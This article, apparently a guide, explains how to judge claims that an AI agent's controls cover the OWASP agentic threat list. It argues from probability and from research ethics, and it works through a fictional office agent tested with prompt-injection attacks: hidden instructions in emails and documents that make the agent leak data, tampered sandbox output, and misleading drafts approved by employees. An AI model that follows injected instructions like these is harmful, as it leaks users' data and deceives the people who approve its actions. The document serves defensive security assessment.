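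A fitted mapping can show that if the allowlist works as described, goal hijack is one of the threats it should help against. Showing that the allowlist does work requires separate evidence.

### How much should a perfect table change a reviewer's mind?

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether a product's controls are good or poor, and receives a table in which all ten entries are "covered". The rule is

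odds after seeing the table = odds before × P(all covered, if good) / P(all covered, if poor)

A team that searches for matches will fill the table almost whatever the product is like. Say it reports "all covered" with probability 0.95 if the controls are good and 0.90 if they are poor. The ratio is only about 1.06. A reviewer who started at even odds should now believe that the controls are good with probability

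0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Now suppose the team attacks its agent before filling in the table, and that good controls produce a perfect table with probability 0.80 and poor ones with probability 0.20. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a perfect table should raise the same reviewer's confidence that the controls are good from 50% to 80%.

| Reviewer's belief beforehand that the controls are good | After a perfect fitted table | After a perfect tested table |
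|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | 80% |
| 80% | 81% | 94% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They apply to the table as a whole. The same people filled in all ten rows with the same method, so counting each row as separate evidence would exaggerate the table's value.

An admitted gap is much more informative. In the fitted case, a team with good controls leaves a gap 5% of the time and a team with poor controls leaves one 10% of the time. A gap therefore lowers the reviewer's belief that the team has good controls from 50% to 33%.

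Testing can make a vendor look worse, because in this example even good controls fail to produce a perfect table one time in five. A buyer who chooses only by the number of favourable rows will therefore tend to reward vendors that didn't test.

### Designing controls for a list is good practice

A team might object that its controls match the OWASP entries because it read the list before designing the agent. That is how engineers should use a list. If they read ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning and add a check on what the agent stores, they have fitted the design to the list, and the agent is probably safer.

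A team can legitimately design a check for a listed threat such as ASI06. The mistake is to then mark ASI06 "covered" because the check was built for it, since a check's purpose isn't evidence that it works.

A mapping can still be tested if its verdicts came after the design. Microsoft wrote its strict mapping of the Agent Governance Toolkit after the toolkit existed, but it tried to bypass each mitigation, and an attempt could have shown that a mitigation was worthless. Mayo describes reliable work of this kind as following the evidence, and unreliable work as taking the data "where we want it to go".

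Designing for a list carries a smaller risk, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve drawn through every point on a graph also follows the random errors in those points, so it predicts new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. An overfitted filter might block the wording in OWASP's example attacks but let through the same attacks in other words, and the team could still truthfully report that it stopped every example on the list.

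### Presenting a search as an assessment

In psychology, Kerr (1998) coined the term "HARKing", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. In several surveys, at least 30% of researchers admitted to doing this (Murphy and Aguinis, 2019). A vendor does something similar when it writes "we assessed our product against the OWASP Top 10 and found that it covers all ten risks" about an exercise that could have had no other outcome.

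The Embassy of Good Science's *Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)* also applies the term to researchers who leave out a hypothesis that their results contradicted. A mapping team does this if it tests an entry, fails, and then relabels the entry "out of scope".

Kerr conceded that it was an open question whether the costs of HARKing exceed its benefits, and Rubin (2022) argues in *The Costs of HARKing* that most of the supposed costs are misconceived or lack evidence. In Rubin's example, a researcher finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood, and only then discovers an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood. Regardless of when the researcher found it, readers can judge that theory on its own merits, without the new result, and then ask how much the result adds.

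Rubin's argument is a good reason to publish the reasoning behind each verdict. If a team explains how a control interrupts an attack, an engineer can assess the explanation regardless of when it was written. But the argument requires some support that is independent of the result, such as the earlier research on vitamin C, and a row that only names a feature has none. The argument also doesn't excuse hiding failures. Rubin concluded in earlier work that suppressing a hypothesis is acceptable only if it was poorly tested and has no bearing on the conclusions, and a failed entry always bears on a claim of full coverage.

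### Six checks and where they come from

A reviewer can look for signs of testing in the team's records and can also run checks of their own.

| Check | Where people already use it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the design, list edition, verdict and test | Studies whose authors register their hypotheses in advance |
| Verdicts that changed after testing | Outside reassessments of a company's own security score |
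| Rows that failed | Research reports that include negative results |
| Blind re-mapping by a second person | Studies in which two people label the same material separately |
| Mapping the finished design onto an unseen list | Held-out data in machine learning |
| Decoy entries | Negative controls in epidemiology |

Keeping dated records, reporting failures and having a second person repeat the work are established practice in research and auditing, and a mapping team can adopt them almost unchanged. Unseen lists and decoys are borrowed by analogy from fields where they work, but the data in those fields are quite different from a table of verdicts. No published trial shows how well any of these six checks separates tested mappings of AI threats from fitted ones, so a reviewer should respond to a bad result with more questions rather than automatic rejection.

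### The dated order of events

The reviewer should ask when the team froze the design, when OWASP published the cited edition of the list, when the team wrote each verdict, and when it ran each test. If the team wrote the verdicts before it ran the tests and never revisited them, the verdicts aren't based on the tests. If a verdict is older than the edition it cites, someone probably copied it from an earlier mapping and changed the heading.

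Naming the edition helps even when nothing is suspicious. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, from September 2026, states that it uses the 2025 LLM list and version 1.0 of *Threats and Mitigations*, although newer editions of both were available. A reader can therefore work out that its 25 categories leave out T16 and T17.

Ideally, the team writes down the verdict it expects, runs the test, and then publishes both the expected verdict and the result. A team could cheat by running the test privately first and recording the "expectation" afterwards. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. They suggest that a natural explanation of what she did wrong is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. A reviewer can make this kind of cheating harder by asking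 for the expected verdicts before testing starts, since a date in the team's own files is easy to alter.

Retries are harder to notice. Mayo describes a researcher who keeps collecting data until a statistical test gives the desired answer, which it eventually will even if the answer is wrong. A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a team can do the same by repeating a set of attacks until the agent resists them all. In the example above, poor controls had a 20% chance of producing a perfect table. If the team can try five times and the runs are independent, that chance rises to 67%, and for good controls it is nearly 100%. A perfect table then raises the probability that the controls are good from 50% to only 60%, instead of 80%. The reviewer should ask for the log of every run, including those the team abandoned.

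Committing to a verdict in advance can also bias the test. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Finnur Dellsén, 2025), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated if the theory came afterwards, which favours accommodation (fitting a theory to existing data). Similarly, a team that has already promised a customer "covered" has a reason to go easy on the test of its mapping, so someone who didn't make the promise should run it.

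A reviewer doesn't always need dates to reach a verdict. Patrick Maher compares two people who forecast the hundredth toss of a coin. One has watched the first 99 tosses and can recite them, while the other wrote down all 100 in advance and has been right 99 times. We trust the second person far more, because guessing 99 tosses by luck is extremely unlikely. But Marc Lange points out that this difference in trust nearly disappears if the tosses have alternated between tails and heads throughout, because anyone can then see the pattern.

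The claim "An attacker can't poison the agent's long-term memory because it has none" is like the alternating coin. A reviewer can confirm it by looking at the agent, and it's equally convincing whenever the team wrote it. Dates matter more for a claim like "our filter stops hidden instructions", because the reviewer can't tell from the design whether it's true. Worrall similarly insists that time order has no importance of its own. It is evidence of how the team worked, which matters less if the reviewer can rerun the tests.

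### Changed verdicts and failed rows

A verdict that fell from "covered" to "partial" after a test is good evidence that the test influenced the mapping. A reviewer can look for such changes by asking for earlier drafts of the mapping and comparing them with the test results. Three of Microsoft's agentic verdicts fell to "partial" between its first mapping and its revised one. This is encouraging, but a reviewer would still want to know whether each change came from a failed test, a closer reading of the code or a customer's complaint.

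A mapping with no changed verdicts may still have been tested, because a careful team may have predicted every result correctly, especially if it started with modest verdicts. The reviewer can ask what result would have led the team to change each verdict. "If more than one attack in sixty had succeeded" is a good answer. If the team can't think of any such result, the verdict wasn't tested.

A verdict can also legitimately improve if the agent fails a test, the engineers repair the control, and the agent then passes. Passing the same test shows that the repair works on those attacks, but the engineers knew the attacks when they made the repair. The reviewer should therefore ask for a second test with attacks the engineers hadn't seen.

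Failed rows are similar evidence, because a published failure shows that the procedure could produce one. Kerr lists the loss of "valuable information about what did not work" among the harms of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and the next engineer working on the agent also needs this information.

Teams can easily fake this candour by admitting failure on an entry that no customer cares about, or by drafting an inflated verdict in order to lower it later. The failure should therefore have come from the same procedure as the favourable verdicts. Gore lists "None" under relevant controls for ASI07 to ASI10 and gives a reason for each. For ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication), the reason is that the setup has only one agent, which a reader can check. These entries are honest, but Gore excluded them before testing, so they don't show that the tests could produce a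 bad result. The tests did produce a bad result for the content filter, which made no difference to either agent's score.

### Blind re-mapping

In a blind re-mapping, a second person receives the threat list, the rules for each verdict and access to the product, but not the first person's verdicts. The two then compare their verdicts, using Cohen's kappa if there are enough of them. Disagreements can reveal verdicts that depend on what the first mapper hoped to find, but they can also come from vague rules, so the two should discuss each one before anyone draws conclusions about motives.

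The second person should also be free to choose the controls. If the team hands over a list of pairs and asks "does logging address ASI08?", it has already done the matching. It's better to ask "what in this product, if anything, stops this attack?" and see whether the second person names logging.

The comparison is more useful when each link has a written reason. Kumar and colleagues store the reason and source for every link between an incident and an OWASP entry, so a later reader can retrace the decision. In a blind check, the second person should see the written reasons only after committing to a verdict, because a plausible explanation is hard to ignore.

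The easiest way to game the check is to choose a second mapper who is a colleague and worked on the product or wants the sale. A subtler way is to give the second mapper only the marketing documents, so that both mappers rely on the same claims. The reviewer should therefore choose the second mapper, or at least ask what material that person saw.

### A list the authors had not used

Machine-learning researchers guard against overfitting by training a model on some of their data and testing it on the data they held out. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) describes the usual version, in which training stops once the error on the held-out data begins to rise. Schmidt notes that this often works, although the justification is usually only a rule of thumb.

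A reviewer can test a mapping by freezing the agent's design and mapping it onto a threat list that the team didn't use when designing it. If the team worked from OWASP's agentic Top 10, the reviewer could choose techniques from MITRE ATLAS, or draw twenty at random from the 193 threats that Nguyen and colleagues compiled. The reviewer should choose after the freeze, because a team that knows the list in advance can prepare for it.

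In Hitchcock and Sober's story of two scientists, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. If we can examine both theories and calculate how accurate each is likely to be, knowing how they were built adds nothing. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed to predict the rest of the data. Most buyers can't examine an agent's controls in detail, so Penny's kind of success is useful evidence for them.

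A new edition of a threat list gives reviewers an unseen list to test a mapping against, so they don't have to write one. A team that froze its design in early 2026 could map it onto the LLM list that OWASP published in August. Most entries were already in the 2025 edition, so the informative ones are those whose scope changed, such as hidden context exposure. The check is weaker if anyone on the team followed the drafts.

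Suppose an agent's controls stop 90% of the variants a team tested from the OWASP list but only 40% of those from a new list. The controls may be overfitted, or the new list may include threats that no agent developer can address, such as attacks on the company that trained the model. The reviewer has to read the failed tests to tell which. If a filter misses ordinary hidden instructions because they are worded differently from OWASP's examples, the controls are overfitted.

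Success on an unseen list is also ambiguous. Threat lists borrow from one another, so a new list may contain mostly old threats under new names, and a team that searches for matches can fill in any table. An unseen list can expose controls that were tuned to the old list, but it can't expose overoptimistic verdicts if the same people write the new verdicts the same way. The new verdicts have to come from attack tests or an independent mapper.

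### Decoy entries

Suppose epidemiologists find that vaccinated people are less likely to die of flu. They could check whether the same people also have fewer car accidents. A flu vaccine can't prevent car accidents, so if they do, vaccinated people are probably more cautious in general, and some of the apparent protection against flu may be due to caution too. Car accidents are a **negative control** here, an outcome that should show no effect unless there is a bias.

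*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2010 paper by Marc Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. By Lipsitch's definition, the treatment must have no causal effect on the negative control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

A reviewer can check a mapping by adding decoys to the threat list, which are threats the product's controls plainly can't address. One for the customer-service agent might be "Fraudsters copy the company's chat page and collect customers' card numbers there". The agent takes no part in this attack, so neither its tool allowlist nor its approval step can stop it. A careful mapper would write "not covered" or "out of scope". Someone determined to fill every row might write "covered: a person approves all large refunds".

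Both of Lipsitch's conditions matter for decoys as well:

- **The controls must have no effect.** "Someone tampers with the model at the company that supplies it" looks like a good decoy because the team can't prevent it. But the allowlist would still limit what the tampered model could do, so "partial" would be a reasonable verdict.
- **The decoy must be tempting.** Nobody would claim that an allowlist prevents earthquakes, so an entry about earthquakes would reveal nothing. The decoy should sound like a genuine entry and be just as easy to match with a feature.

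A reviewer can use decoys to estimate roughly how often the mapper reports protection that isn't there, which is the number missing from the Bayesian example. Suppose the mapper recognises real protection 95% of the time, and the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a genuine entry is covered. If the mapper also marks eight out of ten decoys as covered, a "covered" verdict on that entry should raise the probability to only 54%. If it marks one out of ten, the verdict should raise the probability to 90%.

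Ten decoys give only a crude estimate of the mapper's error rate. Even if the mapper rejects all ten, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, by the same formula used when no attacks succeed. Epidemiologists who use negative controls to correct their statistics need many more. Bots and colleagues cite a study that used 37 for one question and 67 for another.

They also advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. A reviewer should write down beforehand how many decoys a mapper may mark as covered before the whole mapping needs redoing. Otherwise the reviewer can explain away a bad result, just as the team could explain away an empty row.

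Negative controls can raise a false alarm because of an unrelated bias, or miss a real problem if two biases cancel out, according to *Negative controls*, a separate paper on their limits. A mapper might accept a decoy only because it was badly worded, or reject every decoy and still be too generous about genuine entries. Decoys also test only the mapper's judgement. A mapper who rejects them all may still believe that a broken filter works, and only an attack on the agent would show otherwise.

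The reviewer has to write the decoys, because a team that writes its own will choose easy ones, and has to mix them in without labels. Each review needs new decoys, because a mapper who has seen last year's will recognise them, and so might a language model if someone has published them.

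## What does an honest mapping look like from start to finish?

Suppose a company sells an agent for office work. The agent reads a customer's email, searches the customer's documents and sends messages, and it has five controls:

- A tool allowlist restricts the agent to those three functions.
- An approval step holds every outgoing message until an employee accepts it.
- A sandbox with no network access opens email attachments.
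- An input classifier, a small model trained to recognise hidden instructions, screens the text of incoming email.
- A log records every tool call.

The company, the agent and all its test results are fictional. The threats come from OWASP's agentic Top 10, and real companies' mappings show how others have handled the same steps.

### Fix the list and the product

OWASP (2025) titles the current edition "for 2026" but dates it December 2025, so the team records both. It also records the product version (2.3), the exact version of the language model, and the settings, because customers can turn off approval for messages to colleagues and can run the agent on their own servers instead of the supplier's. The team tests the default configuration, with approval on and the supplier as host, and its verdicts apply only to that configuration.

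The team has time to assess six of the ten entries. It gives each of the other four a row marked "untested", because a reader might take a missing row to mean that the threat doesn't apply.

### Split each entry into attacks

LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's framework based on the OWASP list, names six kinds of text that could redirect an agent: what users type, uploaded documents, retrieved content, emails, calendar entries and messages from other agents. The office agent has no calendar and doesn't work with other agents, so only the first four apply. The team tests emails and retrieved documents, and lists attachments and pasted text as untested.

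The team defines each variant by the attacker's aim as well as the route, because the aim determines which controls matter. If the attacker wants a confidential contract, the agent has to send it out, and an employee can refuse to approve the message. But the attacker may only want the agent to tell its own user that a supplier's bank details have changed. The team lists that attack separately because nothing leaves the company, so the approval step never operates.

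For ASI02 Tool Misuse, Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* counts seven attack patterns in OWASP's text, including a tool with broader access than it needs. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an email summariser that can also delete and send mail, an example close to the office agent. The team turns this into the variant "the agent deletes or alters mail". It adds a second variant, in which the agent searches documents endlessly and runs up costs, and marks the remaining patterns as untested.

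LatticeFlow splits the list differently, into 41 controls that a company should have. This is a useful checklist, but a company can have a control and still suffer the attack. For example, one check, which appears under at least five entries, is whether the design includes human approval for high-risk actions. A company whose employees approve everything without reading it could pass that check under every entry.

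### State what each control does, then attack the agent

The team describes each control's effect with one of four verbs: prevents, detects, limits or records. The log only records, so it isn't enough by itself for a favourable verdict.

To test for leaks, the team writes 60 different emails with hidden instructions to send a contract to an outside address. The testers know how the classifier works and spend a week refining their attacks against it before the counted run. With the classifier and approval step off, 41 attacks succeed. With both on, seven attacks get past the classifier and produce a draft. Employees, who don't know which drafts belong to the test, approve two of them. Two successes in 60 independent trials could still occur if the true success rate were about 10%, so the team can't call the variant covered.

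The controls do worse in the document test because the classifier doesn't screen search results. With the controls on, 37 of 60 attacks produce a draft, and employees approve nine of those drafts.

These results make the team doubt the approval step, so it tests that step directly under ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. It plants 40 harmful drafts, each with a confident explanation from the agent, among ordinary ones, and employees approve ten of the harmful drafts. The approval screen shows only the agent's reason for sending a message. LatticeFlow's controls for ASI09 include plain-language risk summaries that the model didn't write, and the supplier could build such a summary from the recipient's address and the list of attachments. This change would help in three rows of the table.

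For ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, the team opens 30 malicious attachments both outside and inside the sandbox. Outside, all 30 run a program that contacts a test server. Inside, none reach the server, so the team drafts the verdict "covered". A contractor then spends two days attacking the sandbox. The contractor can't escape it but finds a way to change the text it returns to the agent. An attacker could use this to add hidden instructions after the classifier has finished. The team lowers the verdict to "partial" and keeps the earlier draft on file.

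The verdict on deleting or altering mail is the easiest to defend because the agent's mail credential only permits reading. A separate service sends approved messages. The team tries all 12 commands that could change a mailbox, and the mail server rejects every one, regardless of what the agent has been tricked into trying.

Two entries can be judged without an attack. ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication doesn't apply, because the agent has no connection to other agents. ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities applies because another company makes and runs the connector that searches documents. A tampered update could copy every document the connector handles. The connector runs outside the sandbox, and the log records only the agent's search requests. None of the five controls would help, so the verdict is "not covered".

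Finally, the team gives the agent 200 ordinary tasks. It completes 191 with the controls off and 185 with them on, and the team publishes both numbers beside the attack results.

### Say who has to close each gap

Some gaps are for the supplier to close and others are for the customer, who may not know it. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* shows one way to separate them. Lakera sells software that screens AI agents' inputs and outputs, and for each OWASP entry its mapping has one column for what the software does while an agent runs, one for what it finds when it examines the agent's setup, and one headed "Your architecture" for what customers have to do themselves.

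In the agentic table, the customer's column has an entry in all ten rows. For ASI05, customers have to supply the sandbox and disable code execution where they don't need it. For ASI08 Cascading Failures, they need isolation and circuit breakers. A buyer who reads across a row can see that Lakera's product is only part of the defence.

Lakera also explains that an empty cell means the layer isn't the main place to address that threat. It describes its protection for ASI07 as indirect because the software inspects the content of messages between agents but doesn't verify who sent them. It marks two features as on the roadmap.

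Lakera publishes no grades or test results in the table, so a buyer can't tell whether its prompt screening stops most attacks or a few. An empty cell could mean a small contribution or none. "Your architecture" also doesn't identify a person, so in a large company the security team and the developers could each assume the other had done the work.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, a blog post about its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, has no customer column, so a buyer has to guess which work remains. The post lists features followed by the numbers of the OWASP entries they are supposed to help with. Microsoft maps the ability to disable or restrict an agent to ASI07, among others. Switching off an agent can limit the damage from a forged message, but it doesn't help the recipient recognise the forgery. For ASI01, ASI03 and ASI09, Microsoft cites only Agent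 365, a product still in preview when the post appeared. Microsoft offers these features as examples and doesn't claim full coverage.

Sometimes neither the customer nor the assessor can close a gap. When LatticeFlow applies its framework to agents on Anthropic's managed platform, one check tests for safeguards on what tools return to the agent. LatticeFlow explains that this check always fails because the platform doesn't support adding those safeguards. It still publishes the check, under three entries. Customers can then stop looking for a setting that doesn't exist and decide whether to give the agent less dangerous tools.

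For the office agent, the team names an owner and a task for every gap. The supplier has to extend the classifier to search results. The customer has to confirm changed bank details by telephone, because the supplier can't enforce this. Customers who host the agent themselves also become responsible for the sandbox. LatticeFlow's sandbox check returns an error for such setups because it can't verify the isolation from outside. The office team likewise marks them "untested".

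### Decide what reopens the mapping

The team lists events that require a new look at particular rows:

| Event | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Hidden-instruction tests and the 200 ordinary tasks |
| New tool, or a connection to another agent | The split into variants, then tests of any new ones |
| Change to the approval screen | The test with planted drafts |
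| New edition of the OWASP list | The comparison of every row with the new text |
| An incident at a customer | The row concerned, with the real attack added |
| Six months without any of these | All tests |

Switching to a new model doesn't affect the mailbox verdict because the mail server enforces that control. The switch could change the hidden-instruction results a lot, since they depend partly on how readily the model follows instructions in an email.

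A new edition of a threat list can require work even if it adds no threats. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list kept all ten categories. A team could update the entry numbers in its mapping in minutes, but it would have to reconsider its verdict on hidden context exposure because OWASP widened that entry's scope.

Guidance also changes between editions. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders, appeared on 10 November 2026, eight days after the fictional team froze its product. The guide doesn't renumber the Top 10, so the team's verdicts still hold, but the team should check it for attacks they hadn't considered.

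### The finished table

All results are invented. "Without" and "with" refer to the controls in the same row.

| Threat and variant | What the controls do | Result | Verdict | Remaining gap and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01: email makes the agent leak data | Classifier and approval prevent most leaks | 41 of 60 leaked without, 2 of 60 with | Partial | Employees approve some harmful drafts. Supplier: better screen. Customer: train approvers |
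| ASI01: a document makes the agent leak data | Approval prevents many leaks | 38 of 60 leaked without, 9 of 60 with | Partial | Classifier ignores search results. Supplier |
| ASI01: email makes the agent mislead its user | Classifier prevents most attempts | 44 of 60 succeeded without, 8 of 60 with | Partial | No second check. Customer: confirm payment changes by telephone |
| ASI01: attachments and pasted text | Not established | None | Untested | Supplier: test next |
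| ASI02: agent deletes or alters mail | Read-only access prevents it | Server refused 12 of 12 commands | Covered | None unless the customer grants more access |
| ASI02: agent searches endlessly | Log records it | No limit exists | Not covered | Supplier: cap the number of searches |
| ASI02: other patterns | Not established | None | Untested | Supplier |
| ASI04: tampered connector copies documents | Nothing | No relevant control | Not covered | Supplier: fix the connector's version and review updates |
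| ASI05: attachment runs hostile code | Sandbox limits the damage | 30 of 30 reached the network without, 0 of 30 with | Partial | Code can alter the text returned to the agent. Supplier |
| ASI07: forged messages between agents | Not needed | Agent has no such connection | Not applicable | Customer: request a review before connecting another agent |
| ASI09: agent persuades an employee to approve harm | Approval prevents some of it | Employees approved 10 of 40 planted drafts | Partial | Screen shows only the agent's reason. Supplier |
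| ASI03, ASI06, ASI08, ASI10 | Not established | None | Untested | Supplier: next round |

### Two summaries of the same facts

The marketing department could write this sentence from the table:

> Five layers of defence help protect against the OWASP Agentic Top 10. An employee approves every outgoing message, and in testing the defences blocked every attempt to alter mail.

The statement is misleading, even though a lawyer might find nothing false in it. "Help protect" is as vague as "supports", and the team hasn't tested four of the ten entries. Employees must approve every message, but they approved a quarter of the harmful ones. The 100% figure comes from the row with the simplest control.

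An accurate sentence can be nearly as short:

> With default settings, version 2.3 partly protects against four of OWASP's ten agentic threats but not against a fifth, supply chain tampering. Of the other five, one doesn't apply and four are untested. Hidden instructions in documents still caused data leaks in 9 of 60 test attacks.

The second sentence includes a bad result because a buyer will otherwise assume a better one. It also names the version and settings, so a customer who has turned off approval will know the numbers don't apply.

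### Formats that can hold the evidence

A spreadsheet is enough for twelve rows. A company with hundreds of controls and several threat lists may want a format that software can check and update.

NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* describes a mapping model in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). The model can record how two items relate, the method and reasons for matching them, a confidence score, the gaps, and the people responsible. The mapping file also has a section for attachments, where a team could put its test reports.

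An example from NIST shows why a mapping has to give the reason for each relation. One control requires TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and another requires TLS version 1.2 or above. When NIST compares the wording, it calls the first a subset of the second, because an assessor of the second has to run more tests. When it compares the results, it calls the first a superset, because the first permits four versions of TLS and the second only two. A reader who saw only "subset" could conclude that any company meeting the first control also meets the second, even though the company might still be using version 1.0.

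NIST considers the comparison by wording the best suited to automation, but it is the least useful one for a threat mapping.

OSCAL also fits threats awkwardly, because NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* describes the format as a way to relate one collection of controls to another. The office team could work around this by rewriting each variant as a requirement, such as "the agent must not send documents to unapproved addresses". OSCAL Foundation (2025) lists a similar use, in which a company builds its own set of controls and maps it to outside requirements "to demonstrate coverage". But the mapping would then show only that the company has a matching requirement, and the team would still need the test reports to show that the agent meets it.

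Matentzoglu and colleagues, who link scientific vocabularies, designed the format described in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2022) to make "imprecision, inaccuracy and incompleteness in mappings explicit". Each link is one row of a table. A sample in Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* links "apple" in one food vocabulary to "apple (whole)" in another, with a confidence of 0.95 and a comment explaining why the mapper rejected sliced apples. Most threat mappings don't record the rejected alternative, although a reviewer would want to know it.

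SSSOM doesn't prescribe the relation, according to cybersader's *SSSOM*, a project that applies the standard to security frameworks. A team can therefore define "partly prevents" and use it. The office agent's first row might look like this:

| SSSOM field | Value |
|---|---|
| subject_id | office-agent-2.3:email-classifier |
| predicate_id | office-agent:partly-prevents |
| object_id | ASI01-2026:leak-through-email |
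| mapping_justification | semapv:ManualMappingCuration |
| author_id | The mapper's permanent identifier |
| confidence | 0.9 |
| comment | With approval also on, leaks fell from 41 to 2 of 60. Search results not screened. |

Two of these fields are easy to misread. The confidence of 0.9 is how sure the mapper is of the link, so it doesn't mean the classifier stops 90% of attacks. The justification field is mandatory, but the value here means only that a person made the link by hand, so a mapper who had never attacked the agent could enter the same value.

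*Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes adding a field to the standard, "derived_from", that lists the earlier mappings a program combined to make a new one. This would let a reader who found data backups listed as a control for password theft trace the error to the step that caused it.

### Would publishing the gaps do more harm than good?

A company might worry that its table will show attackers where to strike, but disclosing some gaps adds little risk. Anyone who can place a file in a customer's shared folder can learn that the classifier ignores documents by testing one hidden instruction. The wording that beat the email classifier is more sensitive because the testers needed a week to find it. The name of the search connector is also more sensitive.

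The office company can publish the table and keep those details for customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. If a gap is serious and easy to fix, the company can also delay describing it for a fixed period while it works on the fix. It shouldn't delay the verdict, because publishing "covered" when it knows that is wrong would be a false statement, even if it has a good reason for secrecy. It should also tell customers at once about anything they have to do themselves, such as confirming bank details by telephone.

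When a company restricts what it discloses, outsiders can't check the rest. An outside reviewer with access to the full test records can partly make up for this, especially if the reviewer can publish an opinion without the company's approval.

The worry about sales is harder to answer. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* states that the company "provides mitigation coverage across all 10" of the agentic risks, and illustrates this with a table of four. The company may well have something relevant for all ten. But a buyer who compares that claim with the office agent's four "partials" will probably prefer the larger number, and the office company will lose some sales.

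A company that loses sales by admitting gaps can recover some of them by giving buyers a question to ask every vendor: "Which attacks did you try, and how many succeeded?" A vendor that tested its product can answer in a minute. If a questionnaire allows only yes or no, the company can answer "no" for threats it only partly covers and attach the mapping table, or ask the buyer to add a third option. Honest vendors would benefit most if buyers changed their forms, since no seller can afford to be the only one admitting gaps for long.

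At the launch of the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an Adoption Challenge that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. Certification could help by rewarding work like the office company's, provided it requires test results. If a full table is enough, it will reward organisations for filling in the most rows, which could encourage overclaiming.

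A third objection, from small teams, is that all this is too much work. The office team spent a week refining one set of attacks, used two days of a contractor's time and several hundred test runs, and still left four entries untested. But an honest mapping doesn't require a test for every row. Marking a row "untested" takes almost no work, and it is more useful to a buyer than a tick that nobody checked.

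A small team should start with the attacks that strangers can attempt and that would do the most damage. For the office agent, those are leaks through email and documents. The team can check claims about permissions next, because a developer can try 12 mailbox commands in an hour. OWASP's free code samples and its FinBot platform, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues recommend for training builders and defenders, can reduce the preparation.

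Removing a function can be easier than defending it. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving agents only as much autonomy as their tasks need. If few customers use document search, the office company could turn it off by default, and customers who left it off would face neither the document leak nor the tampered connector.

Small tests are also good at finding large gaps. The office team's attacks hid instructions in documents, and 15% of them leaked data. At that rate, 20 independent attacks would have a 96% chance of producing at least one leak (1 − 0.85²⁰). Two people could run those 20 attacks in an afternoon and publish a truthful "partial" rating the same day, although they would need hundreds more attacks to show that leaks were rare.
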